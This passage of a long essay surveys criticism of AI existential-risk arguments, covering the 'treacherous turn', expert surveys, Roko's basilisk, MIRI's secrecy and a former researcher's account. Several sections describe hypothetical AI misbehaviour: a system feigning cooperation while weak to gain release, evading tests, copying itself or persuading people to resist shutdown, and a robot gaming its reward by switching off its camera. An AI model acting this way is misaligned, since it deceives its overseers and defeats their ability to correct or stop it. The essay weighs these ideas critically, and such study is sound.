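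The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubted that argument. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he considered a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch coffee. He argued that its makers would have to be extremely talented to build it and extremely stupid to leave out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies that this ignores research on why such drives would appear. But LeCun's point was that engineers would notice and prevent the drives, so answering him requires explaining why the engineers might fail.

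Pinker made a stronger objection in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Engineers already build machines that serve several goals at once, including safety. He argued that an AI would sacrifice safety to its other goals only if it arrived faster than people could design precautions. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected there to be time to learn from each version, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". His confidence depended on the pace of AI, which has since been much faster than he expected. That weakens his argument but doesn't show that the precautions will fail.

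MIRI's reply to the Edge debate also helps to explain why outsiders thought the fear excessive. MIRI noted that thousands of capable people were working on climate change and only a handful on the safety of advanced AI, and concluded that, on the present margin, "much less" top talent should go into limiting climate change and much more into AI safety. This reasoning is partly sound. If 10,000 people work on one problem and ten on another, one more person may well achieve more on the second, even if the second danger is less likely. But the same reasoning only supports moving people until that advantage disappears. Moving 90 of the 10,000, less than 1%, would make the smaller field ten times as large.

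### The machine that waits

The "treacherous turn" did more than any of Bostrom's other ideas to make the fear look immune to evidence. In *Superintelligence* he imagined decades in which AI systems cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Engineers then test a far more capable system in confinement. It cooperates, they release it, and it kills everyone. It had behaved well while it was weak in order to get released, and it stopped once nobody could resist it.

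Bostrom also described a version in which the AI deceives no one. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Even a perfect lie detector would not have revealed the danger in advance.

The philosopher John Danaher made the best criticism of this reasoning in *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may permit suffering for reasons people cannot understand. The usual objection is that someone who accepts this can no longer trust appearances about anything God does. Danaher argued that the treacherous turn has a similar consequence, because if good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, people can never learn from experience that an advanced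 AI is safe. He thought this might be a reason either to reject the argument or to share the worry.

A treacherous machine has to recognise tests in order to pass them, and that makes the hypothesis partly testable. Suppose that engineers stage opportunities for it to escape or seize resources, and that it recognises each one as a test with probability q. When it fails to recognise one, it takes the opportunity and they catch it. A safe machine never takes it. After n clean tests, the odds that the machine is treacherous fall to qⁿ times what they were:

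| Chance q of recognising a test | Odds of treachery after 50 clean tests, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 to 194 |
| 99.9% | about 0.95 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

Passing fifty tests is therefore excellent evidence about a machine that is moderately good at spotting tests, but almost no evidence about one that spots nearly all of them. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent; if the same clue reveals all fifty, they provide no more evidence than one test would.

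The hypothesis is therefore easiest to test early. Unless machines went from not trying to deceive people to doing it flawlessly in one step, some would try it badly and expose themselves. There is a risk that engineers would correct each of these machines until it stopped getting caught, which could produce either an honest machine or a better liar. To tell which, they would have to examine how the machine reaches its decisions as well as what it does.

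So the idea of a treacherous turn protects a belief from evidence only if people use it to dismiss every test that finds no problem, including tests of machines too weak to detect that they are being tested.

### The likeness to religion

Lanier compared belief in AI with religion because the belief seemed to be harming technical work. In an excerpt reproduced in Afflictor's *AI Is A Re-creation Of Some Of The Traditional Ideas About Religion*, he pointed to the expectation of a threshold, "an end of days". He thought that presenting programs as beings led to exaggerated promises, followed by disappointment and cuts in research funding, and made people trust recommendations that nobody had properly tested. He suggested that AI would probably be less of a threat if it existed, but allowed that warnings about it might be useful in calling on people to take more control.

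Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, turned the comparison against the community itself in an October 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He described two ways of judging a strange claim, using the example of people in robes who come to the door with a completely convincing proof that a UFO will land in two years. A listener who takes the "inside view" examines the proof, while one who takes the "outside view" notices the robes and the remote compound and concludes that this is a cult, however good the argument seems.

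Cegłowski thought that the case for AI risk failed on both views, and that from outside it looked like "a form of religion". Believers, he said, expected an all-powerful, all-knowing machine that would be either benevolent or a devil, and he counted four ways in which they expected it to make them immortal. He said that they treated everything as urgent, and added, "And of course, they need money!" He thought the arguments were hard to dislodge because they appealed to religious instincts.

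The outside view is a reasonable place to start, since many groups have announced the end of the world and so far none has been right. But Cegłowski opened his talk with a case that shows its limits. In 1945 some physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. To an outsider, they would have looked like a secretive group in a remote compound wondering whether they were about to end the world. They calculated the answer and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski explained that they could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody had such a theory of intelligence, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance.

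Cegłowski's explanation of why the belief persists has the same fault he found in the belief. If believers hold on to their arguments because of religious instincts, a good answer from one of them looks like more faith. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Gray (2017) replied to the talk point by point for MIRI and dealt with the arguments about AI separately from the question of how such discussions should work. Gray was right to separate them, because a claim can be true even if it is part of a religion.

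Cegłowski also criticised what he called "AI cosplay", in which people who fear a machine that takes over the world start to behave like one. Bostrom had listed six skills that an AI would need to take over, among them strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought that some believers in Silicon Valley were using the list themselves, reasoning that intelligent people should take control before a machine did. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the investment firm Y Combinator, who had founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk and others in December 2015. One example proves little about a whole community, but OpenAI's founders were worried about superintelligence and responded by trying to build advanced AI themselves. That bears more on the critics' claim about organisations than a likeness to religion does.

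### An imaginary security agency

The philosopher Nick Land came closer than most critics to describing the concern with future AI as an institutionalised fear, though he did not call it paranoia. In his talk *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, he called it "a very specifically institutionalized project". He described people who had once tried to produce artificial intelligence and had come to assume it would happen anyway. For them, the main question was whether "structures of security" could protect humanity from it. This fairly describes how Yudkowsky's institute changed between 2000 and 2004.

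An online seminar developed the idea. According to the course description from The New Centre, it was about how a global bureau called "Anthropol" would defend human interests against a machine capable of strategy. The description presents MIRI and the Cambridge centre as early models for such a bureau, though with only a hint of the authority it might need. It also invites students to approach the subject as ironically as they like. bbnotes' *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary, identifies the seminar as lectures that Land gave in 2015, though the summary's wording may not always be his.

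In the summary, a security agency reasons that it cannot rely on an AI looking harmless, because an intelligent enemy controls how it appears. It also reasons that it must act before the threat shows itself, because afterwards it is too late to respond. An analyst who finds Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff convincing still cannot drop the scenario.

Together, the steps can justify almost anything. American officials argued similarly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they took the failure to find forbidden weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. The reasoning needs some limit, such as an estimate of how likely the threat is or how much harm the response would do.

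In these years MIRI and FHI behaved little like Anthropol, since they could not inspect or forbid anything. They acted before the threat appeared by publishing papers and holding workshops, which did little harm if the threat was imaginary. Such reasoning is more dangerous when the people who use it have more power. According to the summary, Land did more than accuse them, and also raised the "crude Marxist question" of whether talk of AI risk was really a confused way of talking about capitalism.

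### When to start work

Ng had said that nobody could work productively on the problem yet. Cegłowski added that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers", interesting to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The phrase "given our current technology" allows that experiments might become possible later. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which brought the talk to new readers ten years later, ends the quotation before that phrase.

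Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the case for starting early had never depended on superintelligence being close. They noted that Bostrom had written in his book that he was not predicting an imminent breakthrough, and that people prepare for climate change although its worst effects are decades away. They also argued that studying AI's risks does not mean neglecting its benefits, just as engineers who study meltdowns are not neglecting the benefits of cheap electricity. As evidence that breakthroughs are hard to predict, they recalled that in September 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine".

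The story shows that an expert can be very wrong about timing, but it is only one story. Yudkowsky had expected dangerous nanotechnology by about 2010, and it did not come. Russell had a better answer to Ng, whose own company was one of many already developing AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compared AI with a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without any thought for what people would breathe when they arrived.

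The value of early research depends on how much of it remains useful later. Suppose engineers will learn the design of the first dangerous machine only three years before somebody runs it, and a year of research before then is worth a tenth of a year after, because most of it will concern the wrong kind of machine. Thirty years of early work by a group of constant size would then be worth as much as the final three. But if the field is a hundred times larger in those final three years, the early work adds only 1%. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for work that more researchers could not speed up later, such as training the people who will teach the others.

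Dafoe and Russell pointed out that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and that nobody had solved it. They meant this as a reason to begin working on it. A critic could argue that 56 years without a solution suggested the problem was not yet ready to be solved, although very few people had tried.

### What the experts thought

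Both sides appealed to surveys. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most cited AI researchers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in 2017. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Grace leads, ran a much larger survey in 2023.

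| Survey | Replies | When? | How bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%), including 29 of the 100 most cited | Even chance of human-level AI by 2040 (median), or 2050 for the most cited | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome: 31%, or 21% for the most cited |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | Superintelligence in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; later: 67.5%; never: 25% | Not asked |
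| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Even chance of human-level AI within 45 years | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction: 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | Even chance of human-level AI by 2047 | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction |

Etzioni presented his results as showing that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as too distant to matter. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was plainly worried. They are right, and the two sets of dates hardly conflict.

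They were less careful with Bostrom's figures, reporting that more than half of the most cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 researchers whom Müller and Bostrom had approached replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Researchers who thought the subject silly may have been less likely to answer. Bostrom and AI Impacts also had a stake in the debate, and Dafoe was one of Grace's co-authors.

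In a response below their article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that data should decide such questions.

The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 45 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 122 years. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. Researchers whose answers shift by 77 years with the wording cannot have a settled view of the question, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make them good at forecasting progress in AI.

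Even so, if the researchers surveyed thought there was something like a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, the community was not imagining a danger that every competent person dismissed. But most of them thought good results were more probable than terrible ones, so the surveys did not support Yudkowsky's belief that disaster was the likely outcome.

### Deniers and paranoiacs

Some critics attributed fear of AI to human psychology. A 2017 essay in Quillette compared it with fear of aliens and ghosts, and traced it to people's suspicion of outsiders, which makes capable strangers more frightening than harmless ones. People may have this bias, but they would have it whether or not AI was dangerous.

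Yampolskiy, whose list of insults includes "paranoid", took the same approach from the other side. He says he first used the term "AI risk denier" in 2015. In his survey, deniers reject all concern about AI, including existing systems, while sceptics doubt only the danger from future superintelligence. The distinction is useful, but he does not keep to it, because he also defines denial as unwarranted doubt about a "scientific consensus" on AI risk. He recommends education as the cure, and repeats proposals from the risk researcher Seth Baum for correcting misinformation about superintelligence, such as ensuring that spreading it damages a person's reputation.

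The consensus he has in mind exists mainly among AI safety researchers. Elsewhere in the survey he says that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, but that this does not matter because nobody settles facts by voting. By the same reasoning, he cannot count the agreement of safety researchers as support.

His account of who is qualified to disagree is even more one-sided. He calls psychologists and web developers "non-experts" and AI researchers the "wrong experts", on the grounds that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. That leaves the safety researchers, most of whom entered the field because they were already worried.

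Yampolskiy also refuses to describe several of Cegłowski's arguments because he considers them too weak. They deserved an answer, even though some have silly names. The "Argument from Gilligan's Island", named after a television comedy about castaways, is that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, so even the best chip designers could not make chips on a desert island. Hanson had used a similar idea against Yudkowsky. In the "Argument From Actual AI", Cegłowski observed that the successful systems of 2016 came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, which had no obvious part that a machine could repeatedly improve. That was a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI would rewrite its own code, although a machine might still improve the methods people use to train its successors.

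In the "Argument From Slavic Pessimism", Cegłowski asked how people who cannot build a secure webcam could hope to build a perfectly moral machine. The argument is weak as reassurance because MIRI had the same worry.

### Three popular objections

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, reconstructs three common objections as formal arguments. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, so the study is not from a neutral party. Most of its examples date from 2023 and 2024, but Cegłowski and Pinker had made versions of two of the objections earlier.

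The first objection is that fear of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Cegłowski had warned that the people in charge of a powerful system of surveillance were "distracted by a crazy idea". Swoboda and his co-authors divide the objection into claims about investment, technology executives, companies and politicians. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether fear of extinction caused it and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They find little evidence of such distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Their analysis is a good answer to the broad claim that everyone had been distracted. It is less informative about whether particular researchers or donors would otherwise have worked on present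 harms, and part of the evidence comes from a single blog post.

The second objection is that AI can cause a catastrophe only with the help of human failings such as carelessness or malice, so reducing those failings is enough. The reply is that this claim becomes empty if every mistake counts as a human failing. An engineer who gives a machine the wrong goal has made a human mistake, but to prevent it people need to know which goals are dangerous, and they learn that by studying scenarios they would ignore if they accepted the objection.

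The third objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he too was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from misuse. Other critics have added that a machine would need people to supply its electricity and chips until robots could run the entire economy.

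Swoboda and his co-authors think that intervening after a superintelligence exists would offer little protection, because it could copy itself, break into other systems or persuade people to help it. They see more promise in intervening when people decide whether to build one, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous design in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

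Their argument about late intervention follows almost directly from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning. The argument leaves out the machines that would come before a superintelligence if progress were gradual. A system that is brilliant at programming but poor at deception might do serious damage and still be easy to switch off. Several years of such systems would give people many more chances to learn from failures than a simple division into before and after superintelligence suggests. Pinker was relying on having those years, but Yudkowsky thought this period might last only days.

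## 2010–2023: secrecy and reports of fear inside the community

Critics from 2014 to 2018 mostly attacked the community's arguments, but its conduct also gave them something to criticize. Yudkowsky banned a thought experiment from LessWrong, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, and a former MIRI researcher said that people around her had treated talking openly about AI as a danger to the world. In each case, somebody regarded an idea as an "infohazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading.

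### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might adopt a policy of punishing everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It would want people to build it as soon as possible. It could not reach back in time to make them, but people who foresaw the policy would have a reason to help. By this argument, anyone who read the post became liable to punishment, because they now knew about the machine. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare.

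An obvious objection is that the machine, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing people who did not help. Roko's answer relied on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its choice. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, relies on a similar idea. Roko's scenario involves a threat instead of a promise of cooperation, and one party lives long before the other.

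But FairBot can read its opponent's code, whereas nobody in 2010 could read the code of a machine that did not exist. If people can't know the machine's policy, the policy can't influence them, and the machine has no reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky rejected the argument on much the same grounds. Other LessWrong users made up rival superintelligences that exist to prevent the basilisk, so anyone who gave in to every imaginable threat would have to obey contradictory orders.

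Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He later explained that the post mentioned somebody who had nightmares about the idea, and he did not want other readers to obsess over it. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work. Protecting readers from distress is an ordinary reason for a moderator to act, but the second reason is harder to defend, because the ban prevented the open criticism that usually shows whether an argument works. The ban also made the post much more famous and encouraged outsiders to think that the community believed the argument.

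There is little evidence of widespread distress. The report of nightmares is second-hand. Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Gwern, a prolific LessWrong writer, said that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and that people who spoke confidently about its victims did not know any.

At least one person developed a related fear. In 2025 the New York Times quoted the blog of Ziz LaSota, who had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. LaSota was the central figure of the Zizians, a violent splinter group that had broken with the rest of the community because it considered them corrupt. The basilisk is therefore poor evidence that members generally feared a vengeful machine, and better evidence that their founder was willing to suppress an argument he thought was wrong.

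### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In 2017 MIRI published Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which treats paranoia as a professional skill. It is a dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet. Coral calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". The "security mindset", a term she takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, also includes distrusting one's own assumptions and trying to make a system's safety depend on as few of them as possible.

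Coral's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. She could encrypt that key too, hide a second key, and continue until there were seven. If each hiding place had an independent 10% chance of failing, all seven would fail once in ten million times. But a thief who can read the whole disk probably gets every key at once, so the chance that all seven fail is still close to 10%.

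A better design stores only a "hash" of each password, the output of a function that is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still can't log in with what he finds, so the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file hidden.

Yudkowsky applied this to AI by recounting a conversation. He had suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight, and someone replied that such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that programmers should not have to guess. He said the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. It should also use only the abilities people have approved, rather than any they haven't forbidden.

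This is a good answer to part of the paranoia charge. Hanson, who thought a sudden takeoff very unlikely, could accept such a precaution without changing that view. But the precaution is easy to take only if people can measure the improvement and make the machine obey the rule, and MIRI's work on corrigibility had found no reliable way to make a machine accept being stopped.

A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that computer security has real attackers, and every break-in shows which assumptions fail, whereas nobody in 2017 had encountered a hostile superintelligence. Coral replies that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, a force that systematically selects for particular outcomes. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. Trying a billion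 random inputs a second would almost certainly never find a bad one, but an attacker who understands the program can look for one directly.

A machine that searched hard for ways to reach its goal might also find such rare cases, without hating anyone. The comparison with hackers therefore requires only a powerful search that conflicts with what people want. The argument about goals and self-protection was supposed to show that there would be one. If that argument succeeds, engineers should adopt the security mindset. But the mindset isn't evidence for the argument, so the comparison gives a critic who doubts that machines would seek power no reason to be persuaded.

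A commenter on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, doubted that the strict standard suits every system. He had worked for a consulting company and seen poor fraud prevention even at large, successful firms. These firms treat their yearly losses to fraud as a small cost and take moderate precautions. He suggested that if security experts were right about such systems, world finance should be about to collapse. Similarly, PayPal did not expect fraud to be a problem when it started, and it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud.

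These firms could survive their losses and learn from them. Nobody could learn from human extinction, so the strict standard fits AI if the first serious failure would probably cause it. That again depends on how fast and how concentrated the improvement is, which Yudkowsky and Hanson did not settle in 2008.

The dialogue is weakest where it discusses who has the security mindset. Coral calls it "not entirely effable" and says that many people, possibly including Amber, will be unable to think that way. Amber asks how people can tell whether they have the talent or are just overconfident. Coral offers no test and warns readers against underestimating themselves. AI safety in 2017 had no equivalent of the attackers who eventually expose a false expert in computer security, so a believer could always attribute a critic's doubts to a lack of talent.

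Coral says that any competent ordinary paranoid asks the most skilled people available to attack an idea. A year later, MIRI made it much harder for outsiders to attack its own ideas.

### "Nondisclosed by default"

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the institute would keep most of its new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI called the work "deconfusion", meaning finding concepts clear enough to state the problem of aiming a powerful AI at a chosen task.

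One reason for the policy was that the research might help people build more powerful AI. MIRI could not tell in advance whether its discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower limits for the result of a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. A safety theory of that kind would be harmless, and MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although nobody could have classified a photograph with probability theory alone.

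MIRI also thought secrecy would speed up the work. Its researchers had noticed that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Secrecy let them have an idea first and consider its dangers later. MIRI said this had helped even when the worries turned out to be "paranoid or silly upon reflection". Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI did not expect outsiders to gain much from half-formed thoughts. It compared its notes to the laboratory journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their content into a few equations.

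The first and last of these reasons are hard to reconcile. Research that is too confused to help other safety researchers is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous machine soon. MIRI answered that an insight might prove useful five or ten years later. That is possible, but it applies to almost any basic research, so the policy needed an estimate of how likely the harm was. MIRI gave none, and said it was explaining its thinking rather than offering an argument that should convince every rational person.

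MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and to raise money, since donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. It called these drawbacks substantial and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. The policy had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint. Donors who believed in the danger had thus made it easier for MIRI to do without outside approval.

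Reviewers had been able to find gaps in the proofs MIRI published and dispute whether the results were useful. After 2018 they could do this only for the part of its research that MIRI released, which it called unrepresentative.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret work had gone badly. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had tried to develop new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the methods used to train neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI had still called its progress steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

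Soares did not know whether the project failed because the staff had carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. Another group might succeed with the same theory if the staff had made mistakes, but other researchers should avoid the theory if it was wrong. Outsiders could have helped to work out which explanation was right if they had been able to read the work.

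The admission counts against the idea that MIRI would say anything to keep donors. MIRI announced the failure while it was spending more than $7.4 million a year, and put off its usual winter fundraiser until its plans were firmer. But it had already received more than $6 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy, so it could afford to wait.

MIRI was also no more hopeful about other people's approaches than before. This was consistent, because one failed project doesn't make the alternatives better. Success would probably have made MIRI less afraid, since the project was supposed to make safe AI possible, but nobody outside MIRI could have checked that it had succeeded either.

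An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* gave a similar verdict on a large research effort, which the comment dated to 2020 and 2021. The employee thought it had been "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. Whether it was a good bet depends on what MIRI had reason to expect when the effort began.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and worked on logical induction. She described her time there and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that she had a psychotic break in October 2017, spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was depressed for months afterwards. During the episode she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers.

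Taylor connected this with what she had heard at work. She recalled that around the beginning of 2017, MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and the institute became very secretive. Management told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, an executive would put people with similar projects in touch. Organisations that handle secrets often limit access in this way so that one careless person can't reveal everything, but at a small research institute like MIRI, the rule also cut researchers off from each other's criticism.

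Taylor also disagreed with the leadership about how soon AGI would arrive. She said people discouraged her from writing a blog post with her own estimate, saying that a real discussion of the subject would make AI come sooner. One person told her that if she doubted the short estimates, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing. She asked whether it was surprising that she came to believe her thoughts could destroy the world after hearing for more than a year that a blog post might.

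She also said that she did some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google or a university, and she thought that ordinary companies often harm their employees too. She added that psychedelic drugs, which she had taken to try to fix several psychological problems at once, were involved in her breakdown.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misunderstood some conversations. She had written that he often said "we" must create a copy of a human mind, using nanotechnology that an AI had designed. He answered that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his correction.

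Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed her account of the causes. He argued in a comment that most or perhaps all of the people who had breakdowns belonged to other circles, which were hostile to MIRI, and he blamed a mixture of drugs and distrust that he thought one of these circles encouraged. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this. He later spoke to the person he had mainly blamed, who disagreed, and then added a more cautious note. The two agreed that a cluster of related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community's social network, but not on how it began.

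Taylor pointed out that Alexander's explanation gave one person remarkable power over other people's minds. Members of the community had just been mocking another Bay Area group, Leverage Research, for believing in something similar. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward".

In December she published a longer answer, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She wrote that only a small minority of the influences on her breakdown came from the person Alexander had blamed, and that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with that person. She also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had experienced psychosis without much contact with the circles Alexander described.

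Taylor herself gave more weight to the work at MIRI. Its researchers took seriously the small chance that somebody might cause a future AI to torture enormous numbers of people, and they studied models in which agents extort each other. According to Taylor, MIRI treated the mathematical details as an infohazard, as Yudkowsky had treated Roko's post. She saw her delusion that she had created hell as a natural extension of this thinking. She also complained that she could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information she needed was secret too.

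### What the testimony can establish

Taylor's testimony is strongest as evidence of what people said and did around her. MIRI itself had announced the secrecy policy, and Soares did not question her honesty. Her claim about the blog post matters most for the charge of paranoia, because an organisation that stops employees from publishing reassuring conclusions, such as a later date for AGI, shows one sign of sustaining a fear. Soares's reply did not address this claim, so the claim rests on Taylor's memory alone, but it describes insulation more directly than anything in the published arguments. Taylor did publish forecasting work of this kind after she left.

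Her account can't show that breakdowns were unusually common. She counted at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions, which makes at least four with her. Whether that is a high number depends on the size of the circle and the rate among similar people elsewhere. If the circle contained 100 people and the normal rate was one case per thousand people a year, one would expect 0.3 cases over three years, and the probability of four or more by chance would be less than 1 in 3,000. If the circle contained 1,000 people and the rate among people of the same age and habits was three cases per thousand a year, one would expect nine cases over the same period, so four would be fewer than normal.

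These figures are invented. Neither Taylor nor Alexander gave real ones, and the circle has no definite size because it has no membership list. Taylor's count may also be too low, since people often keep such episodes private. However, members who had no such trouble had less reason to write about their experience. One former CFAR staff member, responding to a pseudonymous account of members drifting away from outsiders, said that friendships outside the community had only grown stronger during that time.

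Even a clear excess would not establish the cause. The work may have harmed people, but a group that tells young people they might save the world may also attract those who already feel unusually responsible for it. Drugs and lack of sleep could have contributed in either case. Researchers could separate these explanations only by comparing the community with similar groups whose members do not fear AI, such as technology start-ups or campaigning organisations.

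People who work on real dangers, such as nuclear war, can also become ill from thinking about them, so distress does not show that the danger was imaginary. Similarly, the reports of abuse in the LessWrong and rationalist communities, which Bloomberg News had brought to wider attention by March 2023, matter for judging how those communities treated people, but they have no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

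They are still a reason to ask what such a belief does to the people who hold it. Commenting on the Zizians, CFAR's director, Anna Salamon, said that the all-or-nothing idea that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Many peaceful members of the community held much the same idea. It gives every small decision enormous stakes, which makes it harder to tell an anxious colleague that a blog post does not matter.

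## 2016–2026: the old predictions against working AI systems

The four advisers who judged MIRI's theorems for Open Philanthropy in 2016 also helped to write a very different research programme that year. That programme, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), set out problems that researchers could study on existing machine-learning systems. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It argued that discussing accidents did not require bringing in superintelligence, and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

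### A robot that cleans an office

Their main example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess.
- *Reward hacking*: it earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight*: nobody has time to check every item it throws away, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not.
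- *Safe exploration*: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: it takes habits that were safe in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous.

The vase example illustrates Yudkowsky's argument about missing values, since a goal that mentions only the mess gives the vase no weight. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing things. Suppose it earns 10 points for cleaning and loses 3 for every object that is not where it started. The robot now goes round the vase. But if a visitor puts three bags on the floor, the robot loses 9 points, so it has a reason to carry the bags out or keep visitors away. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising only differences from how the office would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then lose no points for the visitor's bags, but "doing nothing" is hard to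 define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

Another remedy is to penalise influence. A measure called empowerment counts, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. A robot that can either cut the electricity to a million homes or leave it on has one bit of empowerment, because it has two options. A robot that can make 1,024 different gestures has ten bits if somebody writes down which one it makes. A penalty on empowerment would therefore be ten times as large for the recorded gestures as for control of the electricity.

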